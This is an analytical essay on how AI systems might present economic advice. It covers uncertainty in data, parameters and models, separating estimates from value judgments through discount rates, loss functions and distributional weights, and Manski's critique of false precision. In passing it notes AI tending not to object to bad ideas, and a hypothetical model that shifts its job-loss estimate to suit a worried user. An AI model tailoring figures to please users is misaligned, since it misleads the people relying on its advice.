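# How AI Advisers Should Present Contested Economic Tradeoffs and Model Uncertainty

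## Economic advice from AI systems and the kinds of uncertainty in it

Economic advice combines a claim about a decision's effects with a suggestion about whether to take it. Governments, central banks and households have long sought it from economists, officials and financial advisers, and now also seek it from language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. On many of their questions about interest rates, budgets or tariffs, economists disagree about the facts and citizens disagree about the goals. A useful answer has to explain what the evidence supports and how much of the conclusion rests on something else.

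In October 2026, American economists began to argue in public about how much of their work AI could take over. The argument started with Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), the president's in-house economic staff, under Barack Obama. Furman had just opened Econvitals, a website of economic data and analysis that he built in his spare time, mostly with Anthropic's Claude. Irwin (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI economic research is getting really good* that if Furman ran the CEA today and had to choose between 20 staff economists and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". He would still want people for meetings, the press and Congress. He thought AI was faster and more reliable for most of the work, and that a well-run system, with separate AI agents checking the facts, was more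 factually accurate than any human. He granted that the best people remain more creative.

Irwin (2026) collected the replies three days later in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the CEA under Joe Biden, answered that the work is "highly bespoke". He said that busy people in the White House want to know what a jobs report means for markets, but even more how it fits the president's agenda and that day's trip to Iowa. He doubted that AI would ever read a room well. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who had worked for Furman at the CEA, asked where senior economists would come from if nobody hired junior ones. She pointed out that Furman's own staff went on to found the Yale Budget Lab and to run economic policy at the Treasury. Casey Mulligan, who served on the CEA in Donald Trump's first term, reported that two federal offices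 needed more economists after he built AI tools there, contrary to what Furman's remark would suggest. Research became quicker and better, which increased demand for it.

In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) regretted the provocative example but then made a broader claim, that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the Council of Economic Advisers' staff of about 35 did when he ran it. As a junior staffer there under Bill Clinton, he had tracked data, written short memos, drafted reports and helped with the forecast. He wrote that AI under senior direction could do 95 percent of that job. He considered the chair's job safe because it consists mostly of briefing the president, testifying and sitting in meetings, not because of the talent involved. Furman acknowledged that his view might be wrong but called it "not so obviously wrong".

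Sahm replied again in a column for Bloomberg Opinion, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026). She argued that AI tends not to object to bad ideas, and recalled a question from her time at the CEA. The president wanted to know why, seven years into a recovery, nearly half of Americans said they could not meet a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something. The staff went through every data set they could find and wrote several memos. Sahm thought AI would have sped up the data work but could not have written a better answer, because nobody had one.

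That last case is the most useful here. Both sides argued mainly from their experience of the job, and they disagreed about who should write the memos. What a memo should tell the president when nobody knows the answer is a separate question. A memo with accurate figures can still mislead by giving one forecast where competent economists hold several, or by presenting a political preference as a finding. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, named a related danger, that AI will hand leaders back "their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis".

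### Central banks and households

Central banks are building AI tools for their own economists. In *AI readiness in central banks*, a report from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, Cova (2026) described significant interest in using AI across a wide range of central bank activities. Perez-Cruz (2026), in *MaRCo@BIS*, introduced a research assistant for econometrics, the statistical analysis of economic data. It is a set of plain-text files read by an off-the-shelf coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs. The files contain the workflow of an analysis, a verified dictionary of standard specifications for economic models, and a tested reference library. An economic model is a set of equations or assumptions that links a policy to its outcomes, and two reasonable versions of one can give different answers from the same data. The dictionary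 leaves the agent less room to choose its own specifications, and it gives whoever compiles it some say over which answers the bank's staff see first.

Households use the same technology for smaller decisions. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, cites recent surveys in which 54 to 70 percent of investors had used AI for investment information or to support a financial decision. Her own study linked the questions that customers of an American wealth-management platform asked an AI assistant with their later trades. Customers who adopted the assistant moved toward index funds, which hold a broad slice of the market, by 7.6 percentage points relative to individual stocks. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, gave the requests to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and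 simulated how people's lives would go if they followed the advice. Most people would have ended up closer to what life cycle theory prescribes, which is roughly to save in good years so that spending stays even over a lifetime. This result is encouraging only to the extent that the theory is right, because the study measured the advice against that one economic model.

The most direct evidence on economic advice in the narrower sense comes from Gorodnichenko and Heil's experiment in *What Would Jeeves Do?* (2026). They wanted to know why people who expect higher inflation change their spending so little, and suspected that many don't know how to respond. Someone who expects prices to rise might buy a car now, pay down the mortgage or move savings out of the bank. In July 2026 they surveyed about 4,000 Americans online through Prolific and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group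 learned the actual rate of past inflation. Another talked for up to five minutes with an AI assistant about inflation and what it meant for their own spending and saving. A third got both the figure and the conversation, and a control group got neither. Afterwards everyone reported their beliefs and spending plans again and divided an imaginary windfall among assets.

People mostly asked the assistant about their household budgets, and it generally told them to cut back. The advice, given in a conversation of a few minutes, changed how their inflation expectations affected both their planned and actual spending. It had little effect on their uncertainty about inflation, their explanations of it, or their understanding of economic concepts.

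It is unclear whether cutting back was good advice. By the textbook argument, buying some things sooner is cheaper if prices are about to rise faster than savings earn interest. The right answer depends on a household's debts, income and job security. If millions of households receive the same suggestion to cut back, total spending also falls, which creates a new problem for the central bank. The four groups don't show what would have happened with a different style of advice, because they did not allow a comparison between the assistant and a human adviser, or between an assistant that gave a range for inflation and one that did not.

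Other experiments suggest that AI advice can make people overconfident. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), 3,132 participants in five experiments answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With that advice, almost nobody declined any more, and participants were right about a third as often as without it, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for accuracy and penalising errors helped only partly. The setting is quite different from a chat about the family budget, and choosing questions the AI got wrong makes the loss of accuracy larger than it would be in ordinary use. These limitations don't as easily explain why people became so much less willing to say "I don't know", which is often the correct answer in economic policy.

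### What monetary, fiscal and trade policy decide

Monetary policy is the central bank's control over short-term interest rates, and its main tradeoff is between inflation and jobs. A higher rate makes borrowing more expensive, so households and firms spend less. Prices then rise more slowly, and firms hire fewer people. EconoFact's *Inflation, the Fed, Tariffs, and AI* (2026), a podcast episode with four economics journalists, discussed a recent example. War in Iran had disrupted oil supplies and kept gasoline expensive, American inflation reached 3.4 percent in August 2026, and the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank) raised its rate for the first time in over three years. An oil shock makes the choice unusually hard because it pushes prices up and holds output back at the same time, and changing the interest rate can counter only one of these effects.

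Fiscal policy covers what a government taxes, spends and borrows. A tax cut or building programme paid for with borrowed money can raise incomes now but leaves later taxpayers with the debt and interest. How worthwhile this is depends partly on the fiscal multiplier, the change in national output for each unit of extra public spending or tax cut. For example, $100 billion of spending adds $50 billion to output if the multiplier is 0.5 and $150 billion if it is 1.5.

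Trade policy sets the terms on which goods cross the border, mainly through tariffs, which are taxes on imports. A tariff protects domestic producers and raises revenue. Its costs fall on buyers, on firms that use imported parts, and on exporters if other countries retaliate, as people feared when tensions with Canada rose again in 2026. The share of the tariff that reaches buyers' prices is called the pass-through. A 10 percent tariff on a $100 import adds $10 to the price if pass-through is complete and $5 if it is one half. Tariffs also affect other policy areas, because they bring in money for the budget and add to the inflation that the central bank tries to control.

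### Why advisers disagree

If a finance minister asks several competent advisers whether interest rates should rise and gets different answers, imperfect data may be part of the reason. Statistics arrive late, statistical offices revise them, and a monthly average can hide changes within the month. Axios reported that US core consumer prices, which exclude food and energy, were 2.5 percent higher in July 2026 than a year earlier. Over the latest three months they had risen by about 0.4 percent, an annual rate of about 1.6 percent. An adviser using the first figure would see inflation above the Fed's 2 percent target, while one using the second would see it below, although the target refers to a different price index. The same release showed gasoline almost 3 percent cheaper, but by the end of July a gallon cost $4.10, up from $3.78 a few weeks earlier. Traders had trouble with such data too.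 In mid-July, Axios reported that mild price figures for June had lowered the market odds of any rate increase that year, but the Fed had raised rates by late September.

Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the size of an effect within a given economic model, so advisers who agree on the data can still disagree about it. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis estimate that households spend about 3 cents of each extra dollar of stock wealth. American share prices rose 80 percent between November 2022 and late July 2026, so the exact figure matters. A hypothetical $10 trillion gain would add $300 billion to spending at 3 cents, $200 billion at 2 cents and $400 billion at 4 cents. An adviser whose figure is one cent higher than another's would therefore estimate $100 billion more in spending and have more reason to recommend an interest rate increase.

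Model uncertainty means not knowing which economic model describes the economy, so advisers disagree about what causes what. The effect of AI itself on inflation is a current example. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* uses a standard economic model in which news of future productivity leads households to spend more before their incomes rise and firms to invest a little early. Inflation rises and the Fed raises rates. If the productivity gains come through after four quarters, the economy can produce more, inflation falls back and the Fed can cut rates. Jeremy Siegel of the Wharton School focuses on competition, which he expects AI agents to increase by shopping around for their owners, holding prices down (reported in Pringle, 2026, *AI may prove disinflationary because agents can negotiate contracts and deals*).

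Measurement is of limited help here. In May, Fortune (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI had added about 0.3 percentage points to one standard measure of core inflation over the previous year and 0.1 points to another. This suggests that AI has pushed inflation up so far, but Siegel could still be right about later years, and Goldman also expects AI to cool inflation eventually. Data can, however, be evidence against a particular economic model. If fear of AI were making people save more, that would push interest rates down, but the Minneapolis Fed found no sign of such caution, with the American saving rate near historic lows. Disagreement among economic models therefore doesn't justify treating them all as equally good.

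Two advisers can agree on everything discussed so far and still recommend different policies. In a hypothetical case, both expect a rate increase to lower inflation from 3.4 to 2.9 percent and eliminate 300,000 jobs. One recommends the increase because inflation erodes everyone's income, including that of pensioners who cannot ask for a raise. The other opposes it because losing a job can damage a life in a way that half a point of inflation does not. They disagree on a value judgment, a view about which outcomes matter and how much. Research on the harm unemployment does could bring them somewhat closer together, but it could not settle how to weigh one person's job against the purchasing power of a thousand others.

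A reply that only notes that economists disagree is of little use to a minister, who cannot tell from it whether to wait for next month's figures, ask for a range, try a different economic model or consult the voters. A confident recommendation that hides these uncertainties is not much help either. A good answer from a language model should presumably state how recent and firm the data are, and how large or small an effect could plausibly be. Where economic models conflict, it should explain which of them would change the advice and how well the evidence supports them. Where the recommendation depends on a value judgment, it should say whose judgment that is. The difficulty is presenting all this in a form that people will take in, whether in a president's nightly briefing book or in a five-minute conversation about a household budget.

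## Separating empirical estimates from value judgments

Economists and philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether an adviser can separate estimates of fact from value judgments, like the one that divided the two advisers on the rate increase. Most of this argument applies directly to a language model that gives economic advice.

### Facts and values in economics

Max Weber's essay *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904) is a classic statement of the distinction. Weber, a German sociologist, had just taken over a journal with two colleagues and wanted to explain how it could criticise social policy and remain scientific. He argued that researchers can work out whether a policy would achieve its goal and what other things people care about would be sacrificed. They can also show people that their goals conflict, or that a goal rests on a principle they never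 spelled out. But research alone cannot establish that the goal is worth the sacrifice.

Weber wrote that the "middle course" is not truer "even by a hair's breadth" than the ideals of the extreme left or right. His warning is useful for language models, which can easily look impartial by recommending a compromise. An AI that recommends half the tariff one party wants has taken a position on tariffs, and it needs to justify that position as much as any other.

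The best-known version of this separation in economics comes from Lionel Robbins's *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), which describes a "logical gulf" between statements with "is" and statements with "ought". Mongin (2018) points out that this passage describes an impossibility more than it states a prohibition. For Robbins, applied economics consists of statements of the form "If you want to do this, then you must do that." A tariff on wheat, one of his examples, works against the goal of giving consumers what they want as cheaply as possible. But if the goal is a secure food supply in wartime, higher bread prices do not make the tariff wasteful, and an economist can object only by showing that the same security was available for less.

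Robbins also had a practical reason for the separation, since people can often settle disagreements about means. He imagined a committee of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. They might well agree on what happens when the state regulates interest rates, "with Lenin perhaps dissenting", even though they would never agree on whether charging interest is moral.

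However, Robbins was too confident in treating it as elementary that a minimum wage above the market level must cause unemployment. In 1994 David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with restaurants across the border in Pennsylvania and found no loss of jobs. Economists have argued about the size of the effect ever since. Robbins was right that this is a factual question, but that did not make his answer correct. Likewise, an adviser who carefully labels the value judgments in a memo can still get the estimates wrong.

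Caldas and Neves found that the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal substantially agreed with Robbins at the beginning of the 1930s. In *Political and Institutional Economics* (1978), a lecture from near the end of his career, Myrdal explained what changed his mind. In his early work, he had assumed that if economists removed the bias from their theory, an objective core would remain, and anyone could add values to it afterwards. He then spent years studying race relations in the United States, where even the scholarly literature was clearly biased in various directions. He concluded that values already affect which questions researchers ask, which concepts they define and which observations they select.

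Myrdal's remedy was to state the values at the start and let them openly guide the work. He thought the values had to matter in the society under study rather than simply suit the researcher, and *An American Dilemma* (1944) used the ideals of equality and liberty that Americans professed. He added there that it would be best to work through alternative sets of values, because practical conclusions hold only for the values they are based on. He rejected vague confessions of bias, which do not show how the conclusion would change under different values. An AI's disclaimer that it "may reflect certain perspectives" has the same defect.

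### Advocates and honest brokers

In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke turned these ideas into a set of roles for experts. A pure scientist does research and stays out of policy. A science arbiter answers factual questions from a decision-maker, such as how many jobs a tariff would eliminate. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option. An honest broker sets out the available options, sometimes adding ones that nobody had considered. The decision-maker then narrows the options according to "his or her own preferences and values", in the words of a passage from Pielke's book quoted in The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*.

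Pielke considers open advocacy essential to democracy, but he objects to "stealth" advocates, who present a political preference as if it followed from the science. A language model could do this without anyone intending it. If its training texts mostly discuss tariffs in terms of consumer prices, it may judge every tariff by consumer prices and present that judgment as an economic finding.

Pielke's favourite example of an honest broker is a travel website like Expedia, which lists the flights and leaves the choice to the traveller. But the site has to put the flights in some order, and travellers are more likely to book what they see first. An AI that lists policy options also has to choose how many to include, what order to put them in and how much to say about each. Pielke considers honest brokering very difficult for one person, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything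 relevant, so he recommends committees. A language model can draw on more knowledge than any one person, but asking it the same question five times is no substitute for a committee, because all five answers come from the same training.

### A loss function and its break-even weight

A formula makes it easier to see where the facts stop and the values begin. Economists who study monetary policy often use a loss function, which scores outcomes by how far they fall from the goals. A simple one is

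L = (inflation gap)² + w × (unemployment gap)²

The inflation gap is the distance between inflation and the central bank's target, and the unemployment gap is the distance between unemployment and the lowest rate the economy can sustain. Both gaps are measured in percentage points. A lower L is better, and the weight w sets how much unemployment matters relative to inflation. Economists can use models to estimate the gaps, but the choice of w is a value judgment that data can't settle.

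Suppose a central bank is choosing between holding its interest rate and raising it. If it holds, it expects an inflation gap of 2.0 and an unemployment gap of 0.5. If it raises, it expects 1.2 and 1.5. The losses are

- hold: 2.0² + w × 0.5² = 4 + 0.25w
- raise: 1.2² + w × 1.5² = 1.44 + 2.25w

The two are equal when 2.56 = 2w, so the break-even weight is 1.28. Anyone with a lower weight should prefer to raise the rate, and anyone with a higher weight should prefer to hold it.

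Another economic model might give interest rates a weaker effect on prices. In this weak-effect version, raising the rate eliminates just as many jobs but reduces the inflation gap only to 1.7. The loss from raising the rate becomes 2.89 + 2.25w, and the break-even weight falls to 1.11 / 2, or about 0.56. The table shows what this means for three imaginary members of the bank's committee.

| Member | w | Loss from holding | Loss from raising, strong effect | Loss from raising, weak effect |
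|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.4 | 4.10 | 2.34 | 3.79 |
| Ben | 1.0 | 4.25 | 3.69 | 5.14 |
| Cora | 2.0 | 4.50 | 5.94 | 7.39 |

Ben wants to raise the rate if the effect is strong and hold it if the effect is weak. His values are the same in both cases, so better research could settle his choice. Ada wants to raise the rate and Cora wants to hold it under either economic model, so they could agree on every number in the table and still vote against each other. An adviser could help Ben by offering another study of how interest rates affect prices, but the study would not help Ada or Cora with this decision. Rules for combining the two models would give Ben a single break-even weight, but it would lie between 0.56 and 1.28 and so would not affect Ada's or Cora's choice.

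Ben's weight has precedent. In 2012 Janet Yellen, then vice chair of the Fed, presented simulations that gave equal weight to the two squared gaps and included a term to discourage abrupt changes in the interest rate.

Few people know their own w, and a minister will not learn much from hearing "1.28". An adviser can say more plainly that raising the rate adds one percentage point to unemployment, or about 1.7 million people in a labour force the size of America's. It also lowers inflation by 0.8 points if the effect is strong and 0.3 points if it is weak. Most people can form a view on whether that is a good trade.

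The plain version has another advantage, because the formula contains a value judgment besides w. Squaring makes a gap of two points count four times as much as a gap of one. Without the squares, the loss from holding is 2.0 + 0.5w, the loss from raising is 1.2 + 1.5w, and the break-even weight under the strong-effect economic model drops from 1.28 to 0.8. Ben, with his weight of 1, would now hold the rate, even though the economy is the same and he would probably say his values are too. The result depends on whether one large miss is worse than two small ones, and few people would notice that the formula includes this judgment. The formula also leaves out who loses their jobs and how long they stay unemployed.

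### Values inside technical choices

The example states its most important value judgment explicitly, as w. In practice, numbers that look purely technical often depend on value judgments, and an AI that copies such a number from a source also copies those judgments.

The discount rate is the classic case. It converts future costs and benefits into today's money, and a higher rate makes the future count for less. One common way to set it is the Ramsey formula

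r = δ + η × g

Here δ is how much less someone's welfare counts for each year it lies in the future, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer. In his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, Nicholas Stern used 0.1 percent for δ, 1 for η and 1.3 percent for g, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 percent. William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for climate economics, used 1.5 percent for δ, 2 for η and about 2 percent for g, which gives 5.5 percent. A million dollars of climate damage a hundred years from now is worth about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and about $4,700 at Nordhaus's. When Nordhaus put Stern's discounting into his model without changing the climate science, the model's optimal near-term carbon price rose roughly tenfold.

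Part of this disagreement is factual. Stern's discount rate would have been 2.1 percent if he had changed only his growth forecast to match Nordhaus's, and Nordhaus's would have been 4.1 percent if he had changed only his to match Stern's. The difference in growth forecasts therefore accounts for 0.7 points of the 4.1-point gap using Stern's δ and η, or 1.4 points using Nordhaus's. The differences in δ and η account for the rest.

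Stern argued that the only good reason to count later people's welfare for less is the chance that they will never exist. Nordhaus thought the discount rate should match the returns that people earn and accept on their savings. His approach uses facts about market returns, but letting today's savers determine how much people born in 2100 count is still a value judgment. Nordhaus fairly replied that a government using Stern's values consistently would have to demand far more saving than any country does. This is a good argument of Weber's kind because it shows people what else their principle commits them to.

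The US government has changed its guidance on discount rates twice in a few years. Circular A-4, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), tells federal agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version uses rates of 7 and 3 percent. In 2023 OMB proposed a default of 1.7 percent. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, recalls objecting as one of the official peer reviewers. He agreed that 7 percent was too high but thought 1.7 percent was falsely precise and based on a period when the Fed was holding interest rates down. He suggested 3 percent, with higher and lower alternatives, and noted that Britain uses the Ramsey formula to arrive at 3.5 percent.

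The final 2023 version of Circular A-4 used a discount rate of 2.0 percent. According to an announcement on the American Economic Association's website, the rate would fall gradually to 1.1 percent for effects in the 2160s and early 2170s, because nobody knows what interest rates will be that far ahead. An executive order of January 31, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), required OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 version. OMB rescinded the 2023 version that February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, so the 2003 version is in force again.

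A benefit of $1 million in 30 years is worth about $552,000 today if discounted at 2 percent a year, $412,000 at 3 percent and $131,000 at 7 percent. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, which tracks changes to federal environmental information, reports in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* that the Environmental Protection Agency told users of its tool for valuing cleaner air to apply a different rate. The agency also removed the link to the guidance that had specified 2 percent. A language model with training data from 2024 would probably give 2 percent as the official rate, which is out of date. Even if it gives the current rate, the model should say that another administration chose a different one, and show the result at both rates if they lead to different conclusions.

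Distributional weights raise a similar problem. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it. The 2023 circular allowed agencies to count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. McKenney explains the reason in *Updating Circular A-4*, which is that an extra dollar is worth more to someone who has less money. The circular suggested a weight equal to a household's income divided by the median income, raised to the power of −1.4. A dollar then counts 2.6 times as much for a household at half the median income as for one at the median, and 0.38 times as much for one at twice the median.

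A hypothetical rule gives $100 million to households at half the median and costs households at twice the median $150 million. It produces a net loss of $50 million without weights, but a net gain of about $207 million with the circular's weights. The rule breaks even at an exponent of about 0.29, so it passes for anyone who thinks a dollar matters even moderately more to the poor.

Cordes accepted that agencies should estimate who gains and who loses, but he did not want them to combine those estimates with efficiency in one number. He thought the case for any particular weights rested more on what seemed reasonable than on evidence, and he preferred to leave the weighting to "decision-makers and the political process". Robbins had made much the same objection in 1932. He argued that although each person values a second loaf less than the first, this does not prove that a rich person gets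 less from a pound than a poor person does, because nobody can measure one person's satisfaction against another's. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, a synopsis by one of the reviewers, reports that most reviewers considered the changes to discounting, distribution and scope ill-advised.

Defenders of weighting also have a strong argument. Equitable Growth, a think tank focused on inequality, argues in *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* that weights are feasible and correct a bias against people with lower incomes. Leaving out the weights amounts to setting the exponent to zero, and there is no more evidence for zero than for 1.4. If we cannot compare people's satisfactions scientifically, as Robbins believed, we also cannot show that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Cordes's proposal to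 report the unweighted total and then who gains and loses is still the better format, because readers can apply their own weights. But an adviser should not label the unweighted total something like "the economic effect" and treat everything else as an afterthought.

The choice of headline measure can hide even more. *Reforming regulation* (Leiserson, 2026) explains that cost-benefit analysis treats a tax payment as a transfer, in which the government's gain cancels the taxpayer's loss, so only the cost of paperwork remains. In 2024 the US Treasury announced measures against a tax avoidance strategy used by some large partnerships, and expected them to raise over $100 billion in a decade. When the Trump administration moved to reverse one part, its analysis left out the tax revenue and found a single material economic effect, $163 million less in compliance costs for businesses. That figure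 may be accurate, but hardly anyone on either side was asking about compliance costs. Leiserson wants to exempt such rules from the cost-benefit requirement altogether.

Choosing a baseline can also involve a value judgment. In June 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Senate's tax bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years compared with existing law, under which earlier tax cuts were about to expire. Compared with a baseline in which those cuts continued, the same bill would reduce deficits by about $0.5 trillion. Both calculations were correct, but an AI that gives only one of them when asked whether the bill raises the deficit also takes an unstated position on whether an expiring tax cut is something people already have.

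### Can the separation be complete?

Some philosophers deny that an adviser can separate facts from value judgments as neatly as these examples suggest. In their view, even after the adviser has found the hidden value judgments and stated them openly, what is left is not purely factual. Hammersley (2017) defends Weber but acknowledges that social scientists now widely reject Weber's ideal of value neutrality.

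Richard Rudner gave the most influential argument, in 1953, that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer needs better evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Similarly, if an economist is 90 percent sure that a tariff will eliminate jobs in car plants, whether to write "the tariff will eliminate jobs" depends partly on whether a false alarm would be worse than a missed warning.

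Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability and let others decide what to do with it. The economist would write "90 percent", and a car worker and a finance minister could each apply their own threshold. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that someone still has to decide that the evidence is good enough to claim the probability is 90 percent.

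Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in 2000 under the name inductive risk, the risk of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a claim. She showed that this risk arises well before the final conclusion. In research on dioxin, a toxic chemical, pathologists disagreed about whether some rat liver slides showed cancer. Calling the borderline slides cancerous raises the risk of excessive regulation, while calling them healthy raises the risk of harm to people. Reporting a probability at the end does not undo these choices, because they are already part of the data. Economists make similar choices when they drop an unusual country from a sample or decide how many years count as the long run.

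Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that scientists can keep value judgments out of their estimates by hedging until the remaining claim is beyond reasonable doubt. An adviser who isn't sure whether the inflation gap will end at 1.2 or 1.7 can say that the evidence supports a figure somewhere in that range. If the statement is cautious enough, nobody's values would lead them to reject it, so the adviser can make it without a value judgment.

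In the committee example, Betz's defence works for Ada and Cora, who can decide from the range alone because each makes the same choice at both ends. Ben needs to know which end is more likely, and to tell him, the adviser must make some judgment about how much evidence is enough, as Rudner and Douglas argued. Giving him only the range would be accurate but wouldn't help him decide.

The separation is probably never complete, but it is still useful. The judgments that Douglas describes are often small compared with those in the previous examples, where a choice of discount rate changed a result fiftyfold. Advisers can use Douglas's own rule that values may affect how much evidence someone requires but must not take the place of evidence. A minister who cares deeply about jobs has good reason to ask for stronger evidence before supporting a rate increase, but this gives the adviser no reason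 to change the estimate of how many jobs would be lost. A language model that gives a larger estimate to a user who sounds worried about unemployment breaks this rule, even if each of its figures falls within a defensible range.

### Conditional recommendations

An AI can still use something close to Robbins's "If you want to do this, then you must do that", with numerical estimates added. For the invented central bank, it could write that raising the rate would probably raise unemployment by one point and reduce inflation by between 0.3 and 0.8 points, depending on how strongly interest rates affect prices. If the committee would accept that trade even for a 0.3-point reduction, it should raise the rate. If it would refuse even for 0.8, it should hold. If the smallest reduction it would accept lies between those figures, the decision depends on which economic model is right, and the AI should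 describe the evidence on that question. From this short paragraph, each member can tell whether to examine the data or the goals next.

The weights can come from the user. A central bank has a legal mandate, and a finance minister has an election programme. Someone deciding whether to pay off a mortgage early or buy shares can say how badly they would take a year in which the shares lost 30 percent. Myrdal's advice to choose values that matter in the society under study is similar. When the user hasn't stated a weight, the AI can ask for one or work through two or three that people actually hold.

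Sometimes it would be false to tell the user that "it depends on your values," and the AI should simply advise against an option. If another option left the central bank with gaps of 2.1 and 0.6, it would be worse than holding the rate on both counts, so no weight would make it the better choice. The same is true in practice of a policy whose break-even weight is so extreme that hardly anyone holds it.

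It is harder to say whether an adviser should also state its own recommendation when values do matter. Robbins did not object to economists having ethical views. If an adviser refuses to give busy people the recommendation they ask for, they may have to guess it from the order of the options. A stated view is also easier to criticise, which was Myrdal's argument for stating values in research. On this reasoning, an AI that would put a weight of 2 on unemployment does less harm by saying so than by letting that weight influence which studies it mentions.

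The reasons for restraint are stronger for an AI. A government can choose advisers who share its goals and dismiss those who don't, and an economist's readers can find another economist. But one language model may advise millions of people, including officials on both sides of the same dispute, and a slight preference for low inflation would push all of them the same way. People also tend to defer to language models. In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, participants gave up a correct "I don't know" on an AI's advice. People might give up a view about unemployment just as easily, though the experiments did not test this.

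On balance, these arguments favour treating factual conclusions and policy recommendations differently. An AI should volunteer its factual conclusions, including which economic model it considers better supported. It should recommend a policy when the user has supplied the weight, or when every plausible weight leads to the same choice. Otherwise it should give the conditional recommendation first. Whether it may then add a personal opinion depends on its developer's rules, but if it does, it should state both the weight it used and the break-even weight. If the AI chose to hold the rate using a weight of 1.4, and the break-even weight was 1.28, the reader can see that a slightly different view of unemployment would have reversed the choice.

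## Avoiding false precision in estimates

The recommendation for the invented central bank gave the fall in inflation as a range, from 0.3 to 0.8 points. Real policy analysis more often gives a single figure, even when the evidence fits many. The economist Charles Manski (2011) criticizes this in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*. Analysts reach conclusions by combining data with assumptions. With the same data, they can reach a more exact conclusion only by making stronger assumptions, which are harder to believe. Manski calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility. He uses the term "incredible certitude" for conclusions that are more exact than any believable assumptions allow, and he distinguishes six practices that produce it.

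### Six kinds of incredible certitude

A conventional certitude is a prediction that people generally accept as true but that may not be. Manski's main example is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what each bill before Congress would do to the federal budget. In March 2010 the CBO's director, Douglas Elmendorf, wrote to the Speaker of the House that the health care reform now called Obamacare would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. He expressed no uncertainty about that figure anywhere in the 25-page letter, and the New York Times reported it as fact.

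For the decade after that, Elmendorf gave only "a broad range", between a quarter and a half percent of GDP. He told another member of Congress that people's health, their insurance and the way doctors practise could all change too much for a more detailed estimate. Manski replied that these things could change soon after the law passed, so it made no sense to be certain up to year ten and uncertain from year eleven. After talking with CBO staff, Manski was confident that Elmendorf knew the figure was rough but felt bound by the office's practice. The economist Alan Auerbach wrote in 1996 that for many tax changes one could honestly report twice or half the official estimate. By that standard, the $138 billion estimate could have been anywhere from $69 billion to $276 billion.

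Duelling certitudes are contradictory predictions, each presented as exact. The CBO estimated that the health care law would reduce deficits by $138 billion. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, rejected several of the assumptions behind that estimate and calculated that the law would raise deficits by $562 billion. An AI that averaged the two figures to be fair would report a $212 billion increase, which follows from neither set of assumptions. Showing which assumptions account for most of the $700 billion difference would be more helpful.

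When analysts conflate science and advocacy, they start from the conclusion and look for assumptions that lead to it. Manski's example is Milton Friedman's 1955 case for school vouchers, which cited no evidence on how school finance affects what children learn. Friedman answered the objection that private schools might deepen class divisions by saying it was "not at all clear" that they would. This put the burden of proof on public schools, though a defender of public schools could just as well have put it on vouchers. The phrase "there is no evidence that" often shifts the burden of proof in the same way in economic advice. An AI that uses it should also say whether anyone has looked for evidence and whether there is evidence for the opposite.

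Wishful extrapolation means applying a finding to new circumstances without good reason to think it still holds. Influential analyses of American welfare reform experiments reported only the average results of the groups that took part. Officials elsewhere could use those results only by assuming that their programmes would work the same way. Manski illustrates the danger with medical trials, where volunteers may differ from other patients and the trial may end before the outcomes that matter occur. A small vaccine trial also can't show how far a disease would spread if most people had the vaccine. Similarly, a job training course that helps 500 people in one city may help much less when 500,000 graduates compete for the same vacancies.

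Illogical certitude comes from errors of reasoning, most commonly from treating a failure to find an effect as proof that none exists. Suppose a study estimates that a higher minimum wage reduced employment by 2 percent, with a confidence interval from a 5 percent loss to a 1 percent gain. The result is statistically insignificant, but it doesn't show that the increase cost no jobs, because the data are also compatible with a 5 percent loss. Manski's extended example is research on heredity. In 1977 the London Times reported that a study of twins had found a large genetic influence on earnings, and the newspaper inferred that policies against inequality would achieve little. The economist Arthur Goldberger replied that the same logic would rule out handing out eyeglasses if poor eyesight were mostly genetic.

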